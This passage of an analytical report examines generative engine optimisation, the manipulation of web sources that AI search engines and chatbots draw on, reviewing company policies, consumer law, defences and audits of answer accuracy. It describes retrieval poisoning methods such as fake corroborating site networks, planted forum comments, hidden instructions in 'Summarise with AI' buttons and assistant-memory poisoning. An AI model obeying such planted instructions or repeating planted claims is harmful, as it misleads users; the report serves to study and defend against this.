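AI companies can also act against manipulation earlier, when publishers use their models to write the pages. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its model Claude to "manipulate the sources from which search engines or AI systems draw answers" by planting "content that misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence". Anthropic's example is a network of sites that pose as unaffiliated sources and corroborate one another's claims. Related clauses prohibit fake reviews, false identities and selling such campaigns as a service.

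Whether content breaks the clause depends on who appears to be speaking. A bag maker can have Claude write fifty pages of praise for its own site, under its own name, without breaking it, though other clauses prohibit spam and misleading claims. Having Claude write the same praise in the names of fifty supposed customers would break it. A self-promotional ranking page is less clear-cut, because the company's name is on the site but the list may read like an independent test.

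Anthropic announced the policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that Anthropic can now restrict an account if it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version required it to learn of one. The previous version also treated automatically generated content for outside readers as a high-risk use that required human review and disclosure of AI. Anthropic dropped that rule six weeks after Google had called human review critical.

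Anthropic would probably struggle to enforce the clause against a careful user. A request for a friendly paragraph about a suitcase looks the same whether the text will appear in an advertisement or under a false name on Reddit. Anthropic has a better chance with large operations, where one account may ask for hundreds of invented customers, but those operations can move to an open-weight model on their own computers.

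Microsoft's published measures target hidden instructions. After Microsoft found companies planting requests in "Summarise with AI" buttons, it added filters for incoming prompts and controls over what its Copilot assistant remembers, according to Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026). Users can check what an assistant has stored and delete it. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's search covers access more than manipulation.

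### Advertising and consumer law

Existing law covers some of these methods, because it applies to the company that deceives customers, wherever the text appears. In the United States, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones, and forbids companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. The United Kingdom has explicitly banned fake reviews since April 2025. A bag maker that invents satisfied customers risks a fine even if it wrote the text only to influence AI search engines.

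The law fits other methods less well. China's 2023 rules on internet advertising require a visible label on promotional reviews that carry a purchase link. A post written for an AI search engine needs no link, so it can avoid this requirement, although China also generally requires advertising to be recognisable. Customers never read a hidden instruction, so a regulator would have to argue that the company deceived them through the model's answer. A company that ranks itself first on its own blog may have disclosed its identity to visitors, but not to people who see only an AI summary of the page.

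In June 2025, at the end of a five-year inquiry into digital platforms, Australia's competition regulator said that generative AI creates new risks for consumers. eWeek expects Google's rule to add to the regulator's interest. It also points out that a competitor could harm a business by planting false claims about it, even if that business has broken no rule.

### What the technical defences cost honest publishers

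The crudest defence is to filter out whole sources. This works against known propaganda sites, though *SWARM* found that a blocklist missed most of the pages that carried the same claims. It also harms honest publishers who share an address with spammers. For example, Google can act against a free hosting service if a significant share of its sites are spam, so a hobbyist who reviews suitcases there may lose visibility because of other people's spam. Filtering out forums removes the first-hand experience that people go there to find.

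Weighting sources by reputation is less drastic. An engine that counts how many other sites recommend a company can ignore what the company writes about itself. Ray suspects that Google now does this, since the software companies it recommended had far more links and mentions elsewhere than those it cited but did not recommend. A new company has neither, even if its bag is excellent. Companies have also always been able to buy reputation, and the more an engine relies on mentions, the more they can gain by buying them.

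A third approach is to check whether independent sources agree. Suppose three sources are each wrong about a bag's waterproofing one time in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three copied the bag maker's press release, they would all be wrong one time in ten. The engine therefore has to detect who copied whom, and networks of false identities are designed to hide this.

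Running more searches does not solve this. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent's many searches often lead to the same few pages that anyone can edit, so apparent agreement may come from a single comment. Checking for agreement also penalises the publisher that is first to report a true story. A newspaper that reveals a dangerous fault in a suitcase is at first the only source, so a rule requiring three sources would exclude its most valuable article.

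Detecting hidden instructions harms honest publishers the least of these defences, because few have a reason to hide instructions to a model. Some do hide other text for good reasons, and Google's policy on hidden text makes exceptions for menus that open on a click and for descriptions that only blind visitors' screen readers pick up. A detector without such exceptions would penalise sites for being accessible. A security blog that quotes a malicious instruction could also trigger it. Detecting hidden text also doesn't prevent manipulation through persuasive text in plain view.

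An engine can warn readers without removing any sources. When Ray asked about the best SEO experts, an AI Overview included a warning that the industry is "saturated with self-proclaimed experts", and Claude often gives a similar warning. Such general warnings are useful to someone choosing a consultant, but a little unfair to good consultants, because they cast doubt on everyone in the field without identifying any dubious pages. Engines also tend to omit warnings where readers need them most. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, only about a quarter of the answers that used planted content expressed any doubt about it.

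Penalties alone may achieve little even when detection works. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines*, Xu and colleagues describe an "inert" outcome that can arise when good and manipulative pages look alike. The engine penalises suspicious pages only weakly, publishers have no reason to add anything useful, and further updates by the engine change very little. Xu and colleagues also propose giving credit for useful changes.

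### Why penalties reach less far than they used to

When Google demoted J. C. Penney for bought links, it penalised the company that had gained from them. The manual action for "user-generated spam" mentioned in Schwartz's article would instead penalise the forum where a comment was planted, and Google wants to keep Reddit in its results. The site reputation policy does not cover planted comments either, because Google exempts forums and comment sections from it. Southern (2026) uses the Cornell Tech experiments to make the same point about the May rule in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

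This changes the calculation for a company considering cheating. Suppose the bag maker still earns about $6,700 a month from search visits, and a manual action would take away 90 per cent of that for six months, a loss of about $36,000. If mass-produced pages on its own site bring in an extra $500 a month, the risk is worth taking only if the chance of a penalty in a given month is below 1.4 per cent (500 ÷ 36,000). If the company instead pays a vendor (the one in the Fudan study charged $14) to post through other people's accounts, the most likely penalty is that a moderator deletes the posts.

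An AI company may also have no ranking of its own to adjust. Google can demote a page in its index, which makes the page less likely to appear in AI Overviews. But ChatGPT sometimes relies on other companies' searches, and although OpenAI can refuse to use a result, it does not control every list it receives. GSQi observes that a site demoted by Google can also drop out of ChatGPT when ChatGPT uses Google's results. In Chen and Koudas's data, however, 97 per cent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not in Google's top 50 for the same searches, so Google's penalties may not affect most of what ChatGPT retrieves.

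### Whether vague rules favour large brands

Ray suspects that Google gives well-known companies "a bit of a free pass". In her data, an established company could rank itself first and still appear among the recommendations, but a lesser-known one usually could not. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, had published more than 100 such articles before it apparently began to remove them.

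The rules leave room for unequal treatment. Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, including kinds that its policies do not list. Under its policy on links, sending someone a product in exchange for an article with a link is spam. If the bag maker sends a sample to a blogger who names the bag without linking to it, that rule does not apply, and Google's guide does not explain whether the mention is "inauthentic". A large company can pay a specialist for an opinion and survive six months with fewer visitors, while a small one may have to avoid a legitimate review or risk a penalty.

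But spammers can design their methods around precise rules. When Google's site reputation policy referred to a lack of editorial oversight, publishers could defend a rented section by assigning an editor to it. Google published detailed examples for that policy in August 2026, after pressure from the European Commission. Such examples are probably a better compromise than a vague principle or a strict test.

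The record of the 2026 updates does not show that large companies were safe. The biggest loss in Ray's table was for a company she describes as worth $8 billion, and Haynes's new clients are mostly established businesses. Solis's *Google March Core Update Visibility Shifts & Patterns In the US* found that visibility moved towards established brands and dominant platforms, but also towards specialist sites. *Google May 2026 Core Update Analysis*, also by Solis, found that some highly authoritative sites lost visibility because other kinds of source suited the searches better.

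Reputation explains large brands' advantage in AI Overviews more simply than vague rules do. An engine that recommends whatever many other sites recommend will favour those brands under any set of rules, even if it treats every violation alike. Clearer rules would spare small publishers some accidental penalties, but an unknown bag maker that followed every rule would still need other people to write about its bag.

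## Whether optimisation has made answers worse over time

A company that plants a claim and then finds it in an AI answer has shown that it can manipulate that answer, as researchers at Fudan University and in Abu Dhabi did many times. Critics of GEO often also claim that AI answers now contain more errors or bias than they used to, and that optimisation is the reason. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because planted pages may reach too few answers to make them worse on average, and answers can get worse for reasons unrelated to publishers, such as a switch to a cheaper model.

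Answers can also improve while optimisation does more and more harm. In this invented example, a better model arrives in the second year, but optimised pages have also spread:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that rest on optimised pages | 5% | 15% |
| Errors in those answers | 30% | 25% |
| Errors in all other answers | 15% | 8% |
| Errors overall | 15.75% | 10.55% |
| Errors that optimisation adds | 0.75 points | 2.55 points |

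The harm from optimisation, shown in the last row, is the share of answers that rest on optimised pages multiplied by the gap between the two error rates (0.15 × 17 = 2.55), assuming that the pages cause the gap. Errors overall fall by a third, while the harm from optimisation more than triples. A rise or fall in the overall error rate therefore does not show whether GEO is harmful.

### What a proper test would need

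A researcher could begin by putting a fixed panel of questions with known answers to the same engines every month for a year or more. The panel should include questions on which publishers have something to gain, such as which carry-on bags weigh less than two kilograms, and questions on which they have nothing to gain, such as the year a bridge opened. The researcher would have to keep the panel secret. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Bing no longer produces AI summaries for the failed questions that journalists showed the company, so a researcher who repeated those questions would learn little about the rest of Bing's summaries.

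The researcher should also archive every page the engines retrieve, to separate changes in the web from changes in the models. Suppose last year's model and this year's model each answer the panel's questions twice, once from last year's pages and once from this year's. The table shows invented shares of correct answers.

| | Last year's pages | This year's pages |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 80% | 74% |
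| This year's model | 90% | 86% |

Users would have seen accuracy rise from 80 to 86 per cent, even though the newer pages lower accuracy by 4 to 6 points when either model is held constant. A researcher would probably need an open-weight model to make this comparison, because AI companies retire their old models, while anyone can keep and rerun an open-weight one.

Even this would not prove that GEO was responsible, since pages can also get worse because newspapers block AI crawlers or because careless publishers use AI to write. The researcher needs to estimate what share of the archived pages are optimised, then compare subjects where that share rose quickly with similar subjects where it barely rose. If errors increased by 6 points in the first group and 2 in the second, optimisation might account for about 4 points. To check this, the researcher could also remove the optimised pages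 from the archive, replace them with the next pages in the ranking, and have the same model answer again.

None of the audits and simulations discussed here does all of this, so none of them isolates the effect of GEO over time.

### NewsGuard's tests of false news claims

The best-known evidence of a decline comes from NewsGuard, which regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. NewsGuard says the rate rose because chatbots had begun to search the web in real time and were drawing on polluted sources, some of which propagandists had planted.

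NewsGuard normally tests ten false claims per round and asks about each in three ways: neutrally, as someone who assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. The rates therefore come from a stress test and don't measure ordinary use.

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
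| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Much of the increase in repeated false claims reflects fewer refusals by chatbots. When NewsGuard (2025) also counted refusals as failures, the failure rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent over the same year. Because chatbots no longer declined to answer, they both debunked and repeated more false claims than before.

Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 per cent (18 ÷ 69) to 35 per cent. But the questions they had previously declined were probably harder. If they handled the other 69 questions in every hundred exactly as before, 17 wrong answers to the 31 newly answered questions (55 per cent) would produce the whole increase. The figures are therefore compatible with no deterioration on the questions that chatbots were already answering.

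Web search is harder to assess because it arrived at the same time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts but also amplified misinformation. Perplexity had searched the web from the start, yet Euronews (2025) reports that its share of false answers still rose from zero to 46 per cent. New access to the web cannot explain that rise, so it is perhaps the best sign in these data that sources had become worse. But one chatbot gives only about 30 answers per round, and the claims differed between the two rounds.

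The changing claims seriously weaken any comparison over time. If every chatbot failed on a single claim in all three versions, that claim would add 10 percentage points to the round's result. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes that month's high rate to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. In the previous round, which tested claims from the Pravda network, chatbots failed to counter the claims in 24 per cent of answers, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).

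The share of false answers rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as the 17 points over the whole year. The July figure comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). NewsGuard would have reported an increase from 18 to 20 per cent if it had published its anniversary report a month earlier.

Products also differed widely. When tested on the same false claims in August 2025, Claude repeated them in 10 per cent of its answers and Inflection AI's chatbot Pi did so in 57 per cent, according to TechBriefly (2025). Chatbots may use different search services, but a gap this large suggests that a company's own choices affect the result at least as much as the state of the web does.

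The rate has since fallen somewhat. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28 per cent for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) announces another round with the same number of chatbots and claims, but NewsGuard gives the results only to readers who fill in a form.

### Broadcasters' and fact-checkers' tests

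The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a larger test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*.

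EBU (2025) reports the second round of research that the BBC began in February 2025. The new round extended the test to other countries, so its overall figures are not comparable with the BBC's earlier ones. The BBC's own results from the two rounds are a better guide, and they showed some improvement, although errors remained common. This is evidence against a general decline, at least over those eight months. The most visible problem also came more from one product than from the web. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because it handled sources poorly.

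More recent tests have produced better results, but they used different methods. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026, using multiple-choice questions based on each day's reporting by six regional BBC services. The top three answered more than 93 per cent correctly. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 per cent when the answer options were removed, so the multiple-choice format makes the chatbots look more accurate than they are.

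Two weeks are too short to reveal a trend, but the researchers classified the causes of all 1,497 wrong answers. In 39 per cent, the chatbot did not find a relevant enough page. In another 33 per cent, it answered from a page on the same subject that reported different facts. For example, when a BBC article in Hindi put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7 per cent, one model found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 per cent and answered 10. An optimised page could do harm in the same way, by replacing a better one, but nothing suggests that anyone optimised the industry site to mislead.

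The same data show how publishers can change which sources an engine cites by blocking crawlers. The BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, even though every question was based on its reporting, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5 per cent of its answers. If an audit found chatbots citing fewer good newspapers each year, the cause might therefore be publishers blocking crawlers rather than spam.

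In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard compared AI answers with ordinary search results, something most audits don't do. They put two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. This may not be an improvement on the 65 per cent of August 2025, because the 2026 test left out questions from people who want to spread a claim and covered only the six most popular chatbots.

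NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links, although Google's summaries did much better than Bing's. AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use.

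NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. This supports part of NewsGuard's explanation. But the paper compares different topics, not the same topic over time, and a shortage of reliable reporting can make answers less accurate even without optimisation.

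*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to the fixed panel that a proper test needs. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. On the more sensitive civic questions, none of the chatbots repeated the central piece of misinformation. However, they presented outdated rules as current and gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Both errors can occur without anyone manipulating a source. Ten weeks is too short to establish a long-term trend, but Full Fact plans further assessments over the next year. The study also covers subjects, such as voter ID and asylum support, that attract propagandists more than companies with something to sell.

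### Accuracy checks of Google's AI Overviews

At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Both tests used the same 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a public benchmark of difficult factual questions with a single right answer. The newspaper reported that accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent.

At the same time, the answers became harder to check. The share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent by February, according to The Decoder. So although accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent, the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54 per cent (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40 per cent (0.91 × 0.44).

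Oumi compared questions for which it had an overview in both rounds, so neither fewer refusals nor a changed test explains these results. But Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the rounds. The new model probably accounts for much of the gain in accuracy, and may also have relied more on its memory or written longer answers. An overview fails the test if it contains even one unsupported claim, so longer answers would fail more often even if each claim were just as likely to be supported. With only two rounds and no run of the old model on the new pages, nobody can tell how much changes in the web affected the results.

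Google said that the study had "serious holes" and that SimpleQA contains errors and its questions are unlike what people search for. The errors matter little for the trend, since they affect both rounds equally. The choice of questions matters more, because publishers have little commercial reason to optimise for obscure facts, so the test could miss a large increase in GEO on shopping questions.

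Oumi also checked each claim only against the passages that Google had highlighted on the cited pages, so support elsewhere on a page would not count. Oumi found support for only 67 per cent of claims, whereas researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found support for about eight in nine. Oumi uses the study to promote its checking software, although staff checked a small sample of the software's judgements by hand.

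### What happens as AI-written pages fill the pool

Unlike these audits, simulations can change the web while keeping the model the same. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the South Korean search company Naver took 1,000 questions with known answers and fetched ten pages for each through Google. They then added AI-written pages one at a time until there were twenty for every ten originals.

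The researchers ran the simulation with two kinds of added page. To make SEO-style pages, a small, cheap model combined several original pages into one article full of useful keywords. To make misleading pages, the model wrote an attractive article and then replaced names and figures with plausible but wrong ones. In each case they ranked the pages once with BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and once with a language model. The table gives the results after all twenty pages had been added.

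| Added pages | Ranking by | AI-written share of top ten | AI-written share of citations | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEO-style | Word matching | 81% | 87% | 68.2% → 67.7% |
| SEO-style | Language model | 80% | 82% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Misleading | Word matching | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% → 65.6% |
| Misleading | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

The SEO-style pages came to dominate the results without making the answers less accurate. Of these pages, 67 per cent agreed with the known answer, compared with 52 per cent of the original pages from Google. A page that combines several sources has more chances to include the right fact. But somebody has to write those sources first. The simulation kept all ten originals available throughout, so it does not show what would happen if newspapers lost so much traffic that they stopped writing such sources.

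Yu and colleagues conclude that source diversity collapsed while accuracy held up. They inferred the collapse only from the share of AI-written pages, without measuring how many different facts or opinions those pages contained. The inference is still reasonable, because twenty articles drawn from the same ten pages contain little independent information.

They also attribute the 2.6-point fall in accuracy under word matching to the misleading pages, but their own figures make this doubtful. When the language model ranked the results, almost no misleading page reached the top ten, yet accuracy still varied between 66.6 and 69.0 per cent from one stage to another, so a difference of two or three points may be chance. The model that wrote the answers also cited hardly any of the misleading pages that got through.

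*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) is mainly about diversity. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the SEO firm that had estimated the share of AI-written articles on the web. They studied what happens when a model retrieves articles that people have made from its own earlier answers. For example, a content farm might ask ChatGPT for the best travel bags and publish the reply.

In the simplest version, the researchers started with real pages that ChatGPT had cited for a question and generated ten answers from them. They then had the model expand one answer into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and generated ten new answers. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds. In a more realistic version, the new articles joined a growing pool and competed with the originals in a search. For questions such as "best video games", they called the answers collapsed when all ten named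 exactly the same items.

Of 1,528 simulations with 1,019 different questions, 79.6 per cent ended in collapse. In the largest set, which used 742 questions with the competitive search, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7 to 74 per cent. Replacing a single page was often enough to cause collapse. In one set of questions about the best products, places or people, it raised the share from 3 to 23 per cent. Answers did not collapse when the researchers ran the same process without adding such articles.

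The models cited their own articles more often than expected from the articles' share of the pool, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. The final answers were partly arbitrary. In nine runs of a question about the best Twitch streamers, different names remained each time. The game *Half-Life* appeared in every answer at the start of one simulation and in none at the end.

The real web is less closed than these simulations, because people constantly publish other articles, writers use different models, and few publish an answer to exactly the question someone will ask next. The simulations also do not represent GEO very well, because a bag maker would change the answer to include its own bag. They show what can happen when publishers recycle AI answers, whether or not anyone is trying to influence those answers.

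Druck and Smith also ran an AI detector on pages that ChatGPT actually cited. It classified 38.9 per cent of those cited in January 2026 as at least partly AI-written, and 42.7 per cent of those cited in June. For comparisons of products, places and the like, the share rose from 41.1 to 45.8 per cent. These are modest increases over five months. The share of AI-written pages is not a measure of optimisation, because people can optimise pages without AI and AI-written pages may not be optimised.

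### Measuring bias in recommendations

None of the audits above focuses on questions such as "best carry-on bag", which marketers target with much of their GEO. These questions rarely have a single correct answer, so researchers have to measure something other than accuracy.

One possibility is diversity. Druck and Smith ask the same question ten times and record each item's visibility, the share of answers that name it. They also count the different items and compare their order with a statistic called Kendall's tau:

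tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose one answer ranks four bags A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order in both answers and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings score 1 and fully reversed ones score −1. A rising average tau means the answers are becoming more alike.

Less variety does not necessarily mean bias, however. If three bags are the best, an engine should list them every time. Varied answers can also be biased, for example if an engine lists thirty different bags across ten answers, all from companies that had paid a GEO agency.

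Researchers need an independent measure of quality to detect whether answers have become worse. A laboratory could buy a hundred bags, test them for weight, strength and waterproofing, and score each from 0 to 100. If the best three bags average 88 points and the three that an engine recommends average 84, the shortfall is 4 points. If it grew to 9 points a year later on the same bags, the recommendations would have become worse by that standard. Shoppers disagree about how much weight matters compared with strength, so the researchers should repeat the calculation with different priorities.

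A growing shortfall would still not identify the cause. To find it, the researcher could compare companies that invest in GEO with companies that don't, matching them so that their bags score equally well. A more direct test would be to remove a company's own pages from the archived results and generate the answer again. If a bag appears in 60 per cent of answers with its maker's "best bags" list in the pool and in 35 per cent without it, the list adds 25 percentage points. Chen and Koudas measured a different bias by swapping brand names between identical profiles, which shows which brands a model favours regardless of the product.

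Researchers have not yet repeated such measurements over time. In the closest equivalent, Ray's count of AI Overviews about business software, Google cited companies' self-promotional lists less often in autumn 2026 than in spring. This suggests that one kind of bias decreased, but it does not show whether the software Google recommended was any good. Druck and Smith's collections of cited pages from January and June could support a better test. A researcher could have one unchanged model answer the same questions from each collection, so that any difference beyond random variation came from the sources.

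### Reasons to expect better answers

Some optimisation makes pages clearer, and AutoGEO's rewrites kept most measures of usefulness stable or improved them slightly. In the Naver simulation, optimised summaries were correct more often than the pages they drew on. If most publishers optimised in this way, more GEO could improve answers.

Models have also improved. AI Overviews answered more of Oumi's questions correctly after the upgrade to Gemini 3, and the BBC found fewer problems in its second round than in its first. Better models can help with retrieval too. In the Naver simulation, the language model kept nearly all the misleading pages out of the top ten. Yu and colleagues warn that ranking every page this way is often too expensive for a large search engine, but costs may fall.

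Bevendorff and colleagues found that affiliate spam in Google's results fell after updates and then gradually returned. If AI search follows the same pattern, comparing two measurements taken a few months apart could make a temporary decline or improvement look lasting.

These arguments are stronger for facts than for recommendations. The misleading pages in the Naver simulation contained wrong names and figures, which a model can check against other pages. A model has much less to check in an exaggerated claim that a bag is the best for business travellers. Yu and colleagues also tested generic AI-written pages, which models may resist more easily than the tuned product descriptions that Kong and colleagues used.
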